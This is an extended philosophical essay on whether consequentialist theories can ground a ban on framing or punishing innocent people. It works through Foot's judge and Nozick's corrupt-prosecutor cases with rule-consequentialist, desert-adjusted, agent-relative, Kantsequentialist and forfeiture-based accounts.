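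A rule consequentialist can deny that moral reasons come only from the good an act does, but must then say where else they come from. Rajczi examines several answers. Adding equality to the list of goods doesn't help, because more equality is also better, and breaking a rule may sometimes increase it. Derek Parfit argued that the rules with the best results are the only ones that everybody could rationally will to be universal laws. This could give people a reason to follow them, but the deepest explanation would be Kantian rather than consequentialist. A rule consequentialist might also appeal to the value of persons. That value plausibly gives the judge a reason not to have an innocent man killed, but Rajczi sees no reason why valuing persons should mean following whichever rules would have the best results if accepted, and it is a coincidence if both lead to the same acts.

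The rule consequentialist's remaining option is to say that if the code forbids an act, that is itself a decisive reason not to do it. Rajczi grants that this is coherent but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A judge may ask why he should follow rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, when many people don't. He may also ask why the code should promote well-being rather than something else. The rule consequentialist can only repeat that the judge has a reason to follow the code. Rajczi regards these as serious drawbacks but not as a refutation, because every major moral theory has some and we have to choose the one that does best overall.

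Woodard suggests a more natural way for rule consequentialists to describe the judge's reason. They can say that a person's reason to do what they promised is simply that it would keep the promise. The value of the code instead explains why promises give people reasons at all. Woodard compares this with Hart's separation of the aim of punishment from the question of whom to punish. On this view, the judge's reason not to hang the man in Foot's case is that the man didn't commit the crime.

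This partly answers Williams's complaint about how utilitarians look at such cases. A rule consequentialist judge can explain his refusal without mentioning riots or trust in the courts. On Woodard's account, he can also admit that he had a genuine reason to save the five, and that it would have prevailed if enough lives had been at stake.

But the judge can still ask why innocence gives him a reason, and the rule consequentialist will answer by citing what happens when nearly everybody accepts a code that protects innocent people. This raises Rajczi's question again of why the judge should care tonight. Woodard admits that act consequentialists have an attractively simple account, on which every reason is a reason to make the world better, and that rule consequentialists have nothing as compelling. He thinks people who want to explain moral constraints may still prefer rule consequentialism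 on balance.

### Combining the two theories

In *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, Suikkanen (2024) tries to close the gap between what is right and what people have most reason to do. He also tries to answer the objection that rule consequentialists choose rules for an ideal world and then apply them in a very different one. In a case he takes from Hooker, ten people fall off a ship and ten people on deck could each easily throw a lifejacket, but only one does. A code designed for people who all do their share might require only one throw from each, so that person could stop after one throw and let nine people drown.

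Hooker and Fletcher would reject that result, because they expect the best code to contain rules that do not limit help to a fair share. The objection is more troubling for a ban on framing the innocent. Where nine people in ten have internalised a good code, lynch mobs will be small and rare, and a ban on giving in to them will do little harm. A real judge may work in a town where most people have joined the mob, and obeying the same ban there could lead to many more deaths, though still too few to count as a disaster.

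Suikkanen uses two rankings of outcomes. The first is the same for everyone, and an impartial observer would use it to choose the best code. The second is relative to the agent and determines what he ought to do. It includes everything in the first, but also counts his acting from a virtue as good relative to him. A character trait is a virtue if it would be good for everyone in a favourable environment and is also desirable in the world as it is. The best code determines which traits meet the first condition. An act is right if no available alternative does better on the agent's own ranking, so the theory has the form of act consequentialism, and people always have most reason to do what is right.

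Suikkanen applies this to a version of the surgeon case in which an orphan has the healthy organs. Refusing to take them exhibits the virtue of justice, and Suikkanen says the theory would have to count this as outweighing the extra lives, relative to the surgeon. Similarly, if acting justly is worth *v* lives relative to Foot's judge, he should refuse to frame the man when *v* is greater than 4, the net number of lives that framing him would save. On the ship, the virtue of doing one's fair share must be worth less than 9 lives, because throwing more lifejackets would save that many more people.

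Suikkanen does not fix these values. He recognises that his theory turns into act consequentialism if they are very small and rule consequentialism if they are very large. He replies that Hooker doesn't say exactly how much priority the worst off should get either, and that reflective equilibrium can settle both questions. But the unsettled number matters much more in Suikkanen's theory. Everyone agrees on how many people the mob will kill, so the verdict on the judge depends entirely on *v*. If we make *v* greater than 4 because we are sure that the judge should refuse, we have built our conviction into the theory, and the theory doesn't explain it.

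Suikkanen also attaches the extra value to acting from a virtue, and on his view a judge's aim partly determines which act the judge performs. Refusing to frame an innocent man out of respect for him is a different act from refusing out of fear for one's career, and only the first exhibits justice. The theory seems to rank the just refusal highest, the framing second because it saves four more lives, and the selfish refusal last. On that ranking, a judge who would refuse only for selfish reasons ought to frame the man, even though the man's innocence doesn't depend on the judge's motives.

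## Counting unjust punishment as a bad outcome

Suikkanen kept the act consequentialist principle that people should do whatever ranks best, but changed the ranking. Other consequentialists change it more directly, without first working out an ideal code of rules. Smart's sheriff had to frame somebody because Smart judged results only by happiness and misery. If an unjust punishment is a bad result in itself, apart from the suffering it causes, framing someone may not have the best results.

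Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes how this move can frustrate critics. A critic says that a judge who convicts an innocent man to avert a riot produces the best consequences but still acts wrongly. The consequentialist replies that the critic has assumed a particular view of which consequences are good. If the critic cares about the man's rights, the consequentialist will gladly count them among the things that make an outcome better or worse, so the critic can be a consequentialist too.

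### Desert and dominion

Fred Feldman argued in *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995) that the value of what happens to a person depends partly on what he deserves. A pain is worse if the person deserved better, and less bad if he deserved the pain. A pleasure is worth less if he did not deserve it.

Weighting well-being by whether it is deserved could protect a scapegoat. Suppose, using invented figures, that hanging an innocent man lowers his well-being by 50 units and gives each of 1,000 people in the crowd 0.1 units of pleasure, or 100 altogether. A utilitarian who simply adds these up has to approve of the hanging. If undeserved suffering counts triple and undeserved pleasure counts half, the loss becomes 150 and the gain 50, so the hanging is wrong.

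This adjustment does not stop Foot's judge from executing the innocent man, because the five hostages are innocent too. If each death is a loss of 50 units and nobody deserves to die, the adjustment raises the loss from 50 to 150 for the execution and from 250 to 750 for the five murders, so the ratio is still one to five. Someone who adopts Feldman's approach could add that execution for a crime the man did not commit departs further from desert than murder by a mob does. But the execution would have to count for more than fifteen times its unadjusted value to outweigh the five murders.

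In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), the criminologist John Braithwaite and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that criminal justice should promote what they called dominion, roughly secure freedom from interference by other people. A person whom officials might frame at any time lacks that security, even if they never do. This account improves on the usual reply that framings cause alarm when discovered. If officials frame people secretly, citizens are less secure than they believe, so the system fails to promote dominion even though nobody is alarmed.

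However, mobs also threaten dominion. If the judge refuses and the rioters kill five people, nobody in that section of the community can count on being left alone. Whether the judge should refuse then depends on whether an unpunished massacre or a court that gives in to threats would do more damage to people's security. The court may well do more, since giving in invites further threats. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the innocent person's protection is still contingent, as it is in cruder theories.

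### One scale for everybody

A consequentialist can also count rights violations as bad in themselves and give them any weight. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". If each murder by the mob counts as 1 and each framing by a court as 6, Foot's judge must refuse to frame an innocent man to save five hostages, because their murders add up to only 5. If no number of murders can outweigh a framing, he must refuse however many hostages the mob has taken.

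Counting unjust punishment as a bad outcome does not help in the case of the corrupt prosecutor, where the judge can prevent five false convictions only by arranging one himself. If each unjust punishment counts as 1, framing one person gives a total of 1 and refusing gives 5. If each counts as 6, the totals are 6 and 30. Feldman would have to adjust all six punishments by the same factor. Braithwaite and Pettit could point to the danger posed by judges who frame people for good causes, but if that danger is no greater than the danger posed by the prosecutor, it is better for one citizen to lose dominion than for five to lose it.

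Vallentyne (2006) says in *Consequentialism* that many consequentialists no longer think that only total well-being matters, and that some of them care how well people's lives match what they deserve. All else equal, they must still permit someone to torture and kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from doing the same to two.

That conclusion is less shocking in the prosecutor case than it may sound. The prosecutor's five victims are each as innocent as the judge's one victim and have as much to lose. A non-consequentialist still thinks the judge should refuse, on the grounds that the judge owes it to the one man not to sacrifice him for the others. A consequentialist who wants the judge to refuse has to rank five unjust punishments as a better outcome than one.

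Vallentyne (2006) explains in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* how a consequentialist can forbid framing one innocent person to prevent more false convictions, without giving different people different rankings of outcomes. Suppose that violations of rights matter more than anything else, and that an earlier violation is worse than any number of later ones. If a judge frames a man today to prevent five false convictions next week, a violation happens sooner, so that outcome ranks lower and the judge should refuse. This ranking gives different verdicts from a theory with real constraints mainly when every option violates somebody's rights. If a judge must frame either one person now or two people now, the ranking permits framing the one, but some believers in constraints would say that the judge acts wrongly either way.

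Vallentyne describes this ranking only to show which theories escape his objection, and it would be hard to defend. Suppose an official can either delay another court's false conviction from Monday to Tuesday or prevent five hundred false convictions on Wednesday. If earlier violations always matter more, he should choose the delay.

*Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) rejects the common assumption that only principles about an agent's own conduct can support such a limit. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) describes how a view like this, which it attributes to Dougherty and Kieran Setiya, might work for promises. On this view, everyone should want as few people as possible to break promises in order to prevent other broken promises, and should care about this more than about the total number of broken promises. Applied to courts, this might mean that a framing meant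 to prevent other framings counts as six times as bad as any other framing. The judge should then let the prosecutor frame his five, and everyone else should hope that the judge does so.

But suppose that by framing one person the judge could stop two other judges from each framing someone for the same kind of reason. The total is then 6 if he frames the person and 12 if he doesn't, so he should do it. Portmore raises a different objection, that all else being equal, each of us ought to prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves.

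### A different scale for each person

A consequentialist can't establish the constraint simply by ranking the judge's framing as a worse event than the prosecutor's five. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, explains why, using three possible murderers, Franz, Hans and Jens. If one murder by Franz were worse than the other two men's murders put together, Franz would have to refrain from murder even if committing one would prevent theirs. But Hans would then have to commit a murder if that would stop Franz from committing one. Since the constraint is supposed to apply to all three, each man's own murders have to rank as worst for him, and no single ranking can do that.

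In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Amartya Sen proposed using different rankings of outcomes for different people. Regan's reply, *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983), gives the example of a morality on which Jones should give extra weight to the welfare of his own children, and Smith to the welfare of his. Each man should bring about the outcome that ranks highest for him, which may not rank highest for the other. Regan says that Sen discussed such a morality with apparent favour but did not recommend it.

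Sen supported the idea by comparing it to looking at a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and neither judgment is mistaken or merely subjective. In a later article he asked why the state of affairs after Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. Similarly, a judge who signs a false verdict stands in a different relation to it than someone who reads about it in a newspaper.

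Sen's idea doesn't allow people to make exceptions in their own favour, and Regan defends it against that charge even though he rejects it. Jones must help Tommy and Smith must help John, but both follow the same instruction to help their own child. Similarly, the instruction to treat one's own framing of innocent people as especially bad applies equally to the judge and the prosecutor.

Suppose that, relative to the judge, each framing he commits has a badness of 10 and each framing by someone else has a badness of 1. He must not frame one person to prevent five framings by others, because 10 is worse than 5, but he should frame one to prevent twenty. The table compares this ranking with two others. Each column heading gives the framings the judge can prevent by framing one person now, and the figures show how bad it is to frame that person and how bad it is to refuse.

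| Ranking used by the judge | Five framings by others | Twenty framings by others | Five later framings by himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every framing counts as 1 | 1 against 5: frame | 1 against 20: frame | 1 against 5: frame |
| His own count as 10, others' as 1 | 10 against 5: refuse | 10 against 20: frame | 10 against 50: frame |
| His present one counts as 10, his later ones as 1.5, others' as 1 | 10 against 5: refuse | 10 against 20: frame | 10 against 7.5: refuse |

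If the judge's own framings counted as infinitely bad, he could refuse to frame one person even to prevent any number of framings by others. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* illustrates this with lying, recasting an absolute ban as the claim that each agent should treat her own lies as infinitely bad. But if one framing and five framings are both infinitely bad, a judge who had to frame somebody would have no reason to frame fewer people. It works better to say that he should first minimise his own framings and consider other things only to break ties.

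The weights give a surprising result for people other than the judge. Suppose a justice minister has to appoint either a judge who would never frame anyone or one who would frame one person to stop the prosecutor from framing five. None of these framings would be the minister's own, so each counts as 1 relative to him, and he should appoint the judge who would frame one person. A legislature designing the courts would have to reason similarly. The theory can avoid this conclusion only if the minister himself wrongs the victim by choosing a judge for that purpose. He plausibly does, but then the theory must explain when contributing to someone else's wrong counts as a wrong of one's own.

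### The judge's other framings

The last column of the table contains Vallentyne's main objection to agent-relative rankings. Suppose Jones will kill four people later unless he kills Smith now. A ranking that merely makes Jones's own killings especially bad requires him to kill Smith. This would minimize the number of people Jones kills, but Smith would be sacrificed for other people's benefit just as much as if someone else had been going to kill the four.

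In the table's last row, the ranking depends on time as well as on the agent, so the judge refuses. He ranks five framings next month as less bad than one today, but next month each will be a present framing and count as 10. He will then be horrified by what his refusal led to. An agent-relative ranking already makes different people's aims conflict, and making it depend on time as well makes one person's aims conflict from month to month.

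It is also hard to say when a judge would face this choice. If he can refuse to frame anyone now and refuse again next month, he should do both. Portmore argues this about a person who could treat three people properly, but who would in fact mistreat two of them tomorrow if he didn't mistreat the third today. The problem arises only if the judge can't stop himself later. Portmore finds it very difficult to construct a case in which the later wrongs can't be prevented any other way and yet are as freely chosen as the present one.

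In other cases, the agent has already acted wrongly. Frances Kamm imagined an agent who has set a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. A judge would be in a similar position if he had already signed false death warrants for five men and could get them reprieved only by framing a sixth. If all that matters is how many unjust executions he causes, he should frame the sixth man. Almost everyone thinks he shouldn't, which suggests that the number of his victims is the wrong thing to count.

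### Portmore's Kantsequentialism

Portmore calls his theory Kantsequentialism because it combines agent-relative act consequentialism with Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves, whose value we ought to respect. On this theory, an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative whose prospect he ought to prefer. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Respect for persons helps determine what the agent ought to prefer. In particular, he ought to give high priority to not treating anyone as a mere means.

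On Portmore's definition, using a person for some purpose treats him as a mere means if he has not given his free and informed consent and could reasonably refuse to give it. He can reasonably refuse if he has at least as much at stake as any other single individual. For example, Juan can reasonably refuse to suffer a severe headache to spare several others a mild one, but not to save several others from being killed. Foot's scapegoat would lose his life, and no single hostage has more than that at stake, so he can reasonably refuse however many hostages there are. The judge who hangs him therefore treats him as a mere means.

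This explains why the judge with the five death warrants should not frame a sixth man. He has already treated the five as mere means and can do nothing to change that, but he has not yet wronged the sixth. Portmore uses another example to answer Christopher Howard's objection that agent-relative theories rest on a self-indulgent wish for clean hands. Suppose you have poisoned Valentino, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily half that dose each. You have enough antidote to save either Valentino or both of Yasmin's victims. Someone who cared most about not being a murderer would save Valentino, but Portmore's theory allows that you should save the two.

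Kantsequentialism does not make the ban on using people absolute. Portmore thinks a person should commit one murder if nothing else would prevent hundreds of murders by others, or perhaps dozens of future murders of his own. On his view, it is wrong to murder one person to prevent *m* or fewer murders by others, or *n* or fewer by oneself, where *m* is larger than *n*. The last row of the table has this form. The judge should refuse to frame one person to prevent nine framings by others or six later ones of his own, but he should not refuse if it would prevent eleven by others or seven of his own.

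Portmore supports the difference between *m* and *n* with a case about promises. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can help either Mark or the other two, but not both. Most people would say he should break one promise to keep two. But he should not break his promise to Mark so that David can keep promises to Bill and Frank. Portmore concludes that people have a special responsibility for their own promises, which a constraint based only on the victim's status would not explain.

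The example is persuasive about promises, but less so about framing. Joe has already put himself in a position where he must let somebody down, and he can only choose how many people to disappoint. The judge can still avoid wronging anyone today, even if he will do wrong later. The case supports giving special weight to one's own acts, but it doesn't show that a judge may frame one person to keep himself from framing seven.

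Portmore also argues that his theory is simpler than one with side constraints. Everyone should agree that people ought to have certain aims, such as saving lives and keeping promises, and that other things being equal they should do what best achieves them. This is why we expect someone to regret breaking a promise even when he had to do it to save a life. Portmore thinks that if these aims already explain the right verdicts, separate constraints add nothing.

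Schroeder had reached the opposite conclusion about agent-relative theories in general. A traditional theory of duty needs only one rule, "do not murder", which applies to everybody. On an agent-relative theory, Franz's murders are worse relative to Franz, Hans's are worse relative to Hans, and so on for everyone, and a defender of the theory has to explain why these facts are so alike. Portmore can explain this, since on his theory they all derive from the respect that people owe one another. But a believer in side constraints can derive a ban on framing from the same duty of respect without using agent-relative rankings.

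### Whether every theory has a ranking

Consequentializing a theory means counting whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant among the act's consequences. Dreier (1993) set out this general technique in *Structures of normative theories*. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, it outweighs every other consequence. Dreier later claimed that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the rightness of every act. If he is right, some version of consequentialism will match any plausible answer to whether a judge should frame someone, so the disagreement over that question cannot be between consequentialism as such and its rivals.

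Some philosophers suspect that a theory that can match any answer has no content of its own. Brown proves that consequentialism does have content, provided that it means maximising a single thing called the good. He represents a moral theory by a function *R*, where *R(i, A)* is the set of outcomes that a person *i* may rightly choose from a set of available outcomes *A*. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds makes the right outcomes always the same as the best ones. Brown shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

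- **Agent neutrality:** *R(i, A)* = *R(j, A)* for any two people *i* and *j*.
- **No moral dilemmas:** *R(i, A)* always contains at least one outcome.
- **Dominance:** if *x* and *y* are both available in *A* and in *B*, and *x* is right in *A* while *y* is wrong there, then *y* is also wrong in *B*.

A side constraint against framing breaks the condition of agent neutrality. If only the judge frames somebody in one world, and only the prosecutor does in another, the constraint requires the judge to choose the second world and the prosecutor to choose the first. An absolute ban can also break the second condition. If a judge could not avoid condemning one of two innocent people, and the ban prohibited condemning either one, he would have no right option.

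Brown illustrates the failure of dominance with a theory that requires only that an act's outcome contain at least 80 per cent of the well-being in the best outcome available. If the options contain 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the minimum is 96, so the option with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the minimum falls to 80, so the option with 80 is right. No fixed ranking of outcomes can produce both verdicts, because the option with 100 is available and right both times.

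The obvious reply, which Sen suggested, is to rank outcomes relative to each agent. Brown considers treating "good relative to the agent" as one thing that everybody should maximise, just as two runners in a race both aim to win, though only one can. He represents it by ranking pairs of a world and a person. But such a ranking would also compare one world relative to the judge with another relative to the prosecutor. That comparison doesn't affect what either man ought to do, so it could go either way, and many rankings fit the theory equally well. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent, but that under them each person has a different thing to maximise.

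This is a problem for someone who insists that all agents pursue the same good. Portmore need not insist on that and can accept one ranking per person. His theory would still exclude moral dilemmas, as long as each person has a complete ranking and finitely many options. Brown's proof also does little to weaken Dreier's claim about plausible theories, because Dreier allows agent-relative rankings and can deny that theories with moral dilemmas are plausible. Brown himself finds such dilemmas implausible, and he thinks ruling them out counts in consequentialism's favor.

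### What "good relative to the judge" means

The rankings might give the right verdicts without explaining anything. Schroeder asks what it means to call an outcome good relative to someone. It cannot mean that the outcome is good *for* him. A judge who refuses to frame anyone may lose his career, or his life if the mob turns on him, yet under the theory refusing is still supposed to be better relative to him.

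It also doesn't help to say that five framings by the prosecutor are better than one by the judge "from the judge's point of view". In ordinary English, that suggests only that they seem better to him. If the two men's positions are otherwise alike, one framing by the judge isn't really worse than five by the prosecutor. The explanation of why the judge must refuse would then depend on his being wrong about which outcome is better.

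An agent-relative consequentialist could answer that "good relative to" is a technical term, justified by what it explains, like "electron" in physics. Schroeder replies with what he calls Agent-Relative Orangeology, a theory on which everyone ought to bring about as much as possible of what is "orange-relative-to" them. If "good relative to" gets all its meaning from the theory it appears in, the two theories differ only in name. Orangeology would then explain constraints just as well, but nobody would find it attractive, so the appeal of agent-relative consequentialism must come from the ordinary word "good".

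Many people find consequentialism attractive because of the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome. In *Not So Promising After All* (2006), Schroeder argued that Portmore's earlier version of agent-relative consequentialism cannot keep this idea, though Portmore had claimed it as an advantage. People who find the idea compelling have in mind one ranking of outcomes for everyone. Five framings are worse than one on that ranking, so a judge who refuses to commit one framing to prevent five brings about the worse outcome. The agent-relative theory, like its non-consequentialist rivals, therefore sometimes requires him to bring about the outcome that is worse on the shared ranking.

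Regan raised a similar difficulty about judging another person's act. Suppose each person may call an outcome simply "good" if it is good from his own position. A bystander would then say that the judge acted rightly in refusing but produced worse consequences. To explain why the refusal was right, he could cite only the judge's ranking, which the bystander thinks mistaken. Regan did not believe that Sen meant this, but argued that on other readings too, the value of the consequences does not explain why the act is right.

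Regan also thought the comparison with Everest failed. The mountain looks beautiful from one side and not from the other because different patterns of light reach an observer from the south and from the east. But when Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are judging the same broken leg, and no similar difference explains how it could be worse from one position than from the other. The closest Regan could come to understanding the idea was that Jones ought to care more about the broken leg than Smith does, but that seemed to him a rather different idea.

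Portmore's later theory uses this different idea, ranking prospects by what the agent ought to prefer. Everybody understands what it means to say that a parent ought to prefer his own daughter's rescue to a stranger's, even if the stranger's would be slightly better impartially. This largely answers Schroeder's doubt about meaning. The theory also replaces the claim that the judge always brings about the best outcome with the claim that people should do whatever best achieves the aims they ought to have. Many non-consequentialists could accept that, because it leaves open whether the only reason the judge ought to aim at not framing people is that framing them is wrong.

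### Whether the result is still consequentialist

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, Vallentyne defines "core consequentialist" theories broadly enough to include agent-relative ones, on which the value of consequences may differ from one agent to another. A theory is core consequentialist if the value of the consequences fully determines which of the available acts are permissible, and if any alternative with more valuable consequences than a permissible act is also permissible. Such a theory need not require people to maximise value.

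Under this definition, a core consequentialist cannot say that framing the man would be wrong even if it had the best consequences by whatever ranking is relevant to the judge. They also cannot treat two choices differently when their outcomes have the same pattern of values. If framing one man to save five and steering a tram towards one man to save five have equally valuable results, the judge and the driver must have the same permissions. To distinguish the two cases, a core consequentialist has to find a difference in value, for example by counting the injustice of the verdict. Vallentyne objects to "standard" theories of this kind and grants that some with unusual views of value largely escape his objection.

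Other philosophers use the word "consequentialism" more narrowly. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) note that Dreier counts theories with agent-relative reasons as consequentialist, and decline to follow him. Dreier thought the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories mattered more than the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist ones, and that confusing the two had led to bad arguments. Portmore says the label matters little, since people apply it to theories that resemble classical utilitarianism in whatever respect they think most important. For him, that respect is the principle that a ranking of prospects determines which acts are right.

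Whether a consequentialist can welcome Portmore's limit therefore depends on why he became one. If he was drawn to consequentialism by the idea that people act to change the world and should do what best achieves their proper aims, he loses nothing by accepting the limit. But he may have wanted a standard that doesn't depend on who is acting, so that the judge, the prosecutor and the five prisoners could all agree on which outcome to hope for. An agent-relative theory doesn't provide one, and a judge who follows it must tell the prisoners that their five convictions are the better outcome relative to him. Whether it is ad hoc to choose the weights so that the judge refuses is a separate question, which would arise even if everyone agreed to call the theory consequentialist.

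Michael Smith, who had defended agent-relative consequentialism, takes a different approach in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025). He derives two moral principles, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one, and holds that people must weigh them against each other. Someone who approached Foot's case this way could weigh the wrong of framing the man against the five deaths without first expressing that wrong as a quantity of bad results.

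## The view that the limit needs a non-consequentialist ground

Hare's judge refuses to frame anyone because officials make mistakes, and Hooker's refuses because a code that allowed it would do harm. Many critics agree with the refusal but reject the explanation. Tomlin (2017) complains in *Innocence lost* that utilitarian theories of punishment, if they can justify a limit at all, seem to do so for the wrong reasons. On these theories, the objection to punishing innocent people is that it is ineffective, which leaves out what is fundamentally troubling about it. For these critics, the fundamental trouble is the wrong done to the innocent person.

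The reason a theory forbids framing affects what people owe afterwards. Suppose a town discovers that a judge framed a man forty years ago and prevented a massacre by doing so. Most people would think the town owes the man's family an apology because of what the judge did to him. An act consequentialist can recommend an apology too, but only because of the good it would do now.

Tomlin separates when a punishment is permissible from how we should judge it. He imagines terrorists who will commit an atrocity that kills a great many people unless the government imprisons an innocent woman called Ruth for a month. Many people would agree to imprison her but would still think her month in prison regrettable in a way that a guilty person's is not. Like Hart, Tomlin wants a theory of punishment to account for that regret even when punishing an innocent person is justified.

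The complaint is weaker against Woodard's rule consequentialist, whose judge gives the man's innocence as his reason, and against Portmore, whose ranking of outcomes is based on Kant's idea of respect for persons.

### Use, desert and forfeited rights

Kant's ban on treating people merely as means explains the difference between Foot's two cases better than the number of deaths can. The tram driver's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, but the judge can carry out his plan only by hanging somebody. The authorities in Carritt's case also use an innocent man merely as a means when they hang him as an example to others.

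But the ban on using people is not limited to the innocent. A court that jails a burglar to frighten other burglars is also using him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that the state may consider the benefits of punishing someone as long as it punishes only the guilty. Anyone who wants to combine deterrence with the ban on using people therefore has to explain why it is permissible to punish the guilty to deter others, but not the innocent.

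Negative retributivists say that committing a crime changes what a person deserves. The scapegoat deserves nothing for a crime he did not commit, so the judge may not hang him. Merely counting undeserved suffering as worse, as Feldman did, would not protect him from the mob. A negative retributivist has to hold that desert restricts what officials may do, however much undeserved suffering they could prevent by ignoring desert.

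This ground also depends on people deserving things. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for their conduct in the way desert requires, because it results from causes or luck outside their control. If they are right, negative retributivism protects the scapegoat only by forbidding all punishment. According to the encyclopedia, retributivists reply that without desert the innocent have only contingent protection. Even if that is true, it gives us a reason to hope that people deserve things but no evidence that they do.

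A theory of forfeiture is meant to explain the limit without appealing to desert. On this view, everyone starts with a right not to be imprisoned or killed by others, and a criminal loses some of that right by committing his crime. The scapegoat has committed no crime, so he keeps all of it. This also explains Foot's horror at the private person who kills someone and passes the victim off as the criminal. The killer holds no office and arguably punishes nobody, but he violates the same right.

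The theory explains less clearly why committing a crime should make someone lose this particular right. A thief might lose only his claim to the stolen goods. If he loses his liberty because he deserves to, the theory still relies on desert. In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros offered another answer, based on the offender's duties.

### Tadros's duties and Tomlin's two prisoners

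Tadros rejects retributivism because, when he thinks about wrongdoers' lives, he has no conviction that their suffering is good. He doesn't even think it is less bad than other people's suffering. He accepts that using a person as a means is usually wrong, but allows an exception when that person has an enforceable duty to bear the same harm for the same purpose. For example, if I have a duty to accept some bruises to save your life, and I refuse, others may force me to.

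Tadros argues that offenders have acquired a duty of this kind. A man who assaults someone has failed in his duty not to harm her, so he owes her the next best thing, protection from future harm. He can provide some by accepting punishment, if punishing him deters people who might attack her. Tadros adds that offenders can arrange to protect one another's victims, and that victims can transfer their right to protection to their families and fellow citizens. He concludes that each offender owes society as a whole some protection, and that the state may punish him, provided the punishment is no harsher than he has a duty to bear.

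The scapegoat has assaulted nobody, so he has no such debt, and Tadros often writes as if this settled the matter. But as Tomlin points out, innocent people also have duties to rescue others. If Ruth can prevent an atrocity by spending a month in prison, she plausibly has an enforceable duty to do it, so on Tadros's theory the government may imprison her. Tomlin thinks this is the right result. Foot's scapegoat, however, would lose his life to save five strangers, and few people think anyone has a duty to do that.

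But the protection comes entirely from this last judgment. An act consequentialist can agree that we may use people only when they have a duty to accept the harm, and add that everyone has a duty to die when that would do the most good. Tomlin concludes that Tadros's theory is non-consequentialist because of its claims about how much people owe one another, not because of its amended ban on using them.

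Tomlin's main objection concerns how Tadros's theory judges the exceptions it allows. Ruth has a neighbour in prison, Sarah, who has committed a murder. In the first version of the case, Sarah serves fifteen years, which deters three other murders. In the second, she serves a month, and her punishment prevents a threat as serious as the one that led the government to punish Ruth. The two women's suffering is equally bad, and each has a duty to undergo it. Tadros's theory gives a prison guard who knows the truth no reason to regard Ruth's punishment as worse than Sarah's.

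Tadros might say that Sarah chose to commit a crime, whereas Ruth chose nothing. Tomlin answers with a third prisoner, Beth, who volunteered when the terrorists wanted some innocent person to go to prison. After a week she changes her mind, but the government can't release her without causing the atrocity. Beth acquired her duty by choice, as Sarah did, yet nobody would think of the two in the same way. Tadros has also suggested that we have less reason to care about an offender's suffering, much as a parent has less reason to care about other people's children. But the guard knows neither woman personally, so it is hard to explain why he should care less about Sarah without saying that she deserves it.

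Tomlin's own solution brings back forfeiture. Sarah has lost her right against punishment, but Ruth still has hers. The government infringes Ruth's right, meaning that it permissibly acts against it. If it imprisoned her for a trivial benefit, it would violate the right. This explains why the government owes compensation to Ruth but not to Sarah once the terrorists have gone home.

The problem is that Ruth has both a duty to go to prison and a right that nobody put her there, which Tadros has said makes little sense. Tomlin suggests that her duty may be to let others infringe her right, or that she keeps a weaker claim which she must not press for now. Something similar seems to happen when the coastguard needs a man's boat for a rescue. He ought to hand it over, but it is still his boat, and the coastguard should pay for the damage.

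### Bennett against "whatever the consequences"

Unlike Tomlin's limit, Anscombe's had no exceptions. Jonathan Bennett attacked her view and all others like it in *Whatever the Consequences* (1966). His example is a woman in labour who will certainly die unless an obstetrician crushes her unborn child's head. If he doesn't operate, he can deliver the child alive after her death. People who think it is always wrong to kill an innocent human being conclude that he must let her die, since operating would be killing and refraining would not.

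Bennett asked what this difference amounts to. Sometimes we say that a person killed someone rather than let him die because the death was more certain or because the person was aiming at it. Those facts matter morally, but in this example both deaths are certain and the obstetrician aims at neither. The remaining differences are that the operation causes death more immediately and requires a fairly specific set of movements, while almost anything else he might do would end in the woman's death. Bennett could not see any moral significance in these differences, and concluded that someone who accepts such a principle is either obeying an authority or has failed to see what it involves.

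This argument does not transfer easily to Foot's judge. Bennett granted that it matters whether someone acts for the sake of a death, and the judge convicts the man so that the crowd will see him die. If the judge refused, he would not be aiming at the hostages' deaths. So a person can agree with Bennett about the obstetrician and still condemn the judge for using the scapegoat. But this shows only that framing someone is worse than letting someone die, not that it is wrong whatever the consequences.

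Bennett also thought Anscombe had blurred her own position. When asked about the government threatened with hydrogen bombs, she answered that it might find some other way out. Bennett observed that this is a reason to think executing an innocent man will never in fact be the best choice. One can dispute that claim with evidence about what would avert the war. But under Anscombe's principle, it is settled in advance that the possibilities make no difference, so she had no need to mention them.

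Some defenders of absolute rules say instead that people who allow exceptions will make them carelessly or selfishly. Bennett agreed that this is a danger, but it is a danger of bad consequences, to be weighed against the harm of keeping the rule. An obstetrician worried about his own judgment could decide in some detail beforehand when he would operate. Bennett argued that if the mere risk of misusing exceptions justified never making any, it would also justify never leaving a bucket in a hallway.

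### The paradox of deontology

Most of Bennett's criticism does not apply to a limit that allows exceptions to prevent a large enough disaster. Nozick's case of the corrupt prosecutor, where one false conviction would prevent five, is still a problem for it. If convicting an innocent person is such a serious wrong, why may the judge not do it once to prevent five such convictions? Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of theories on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results.

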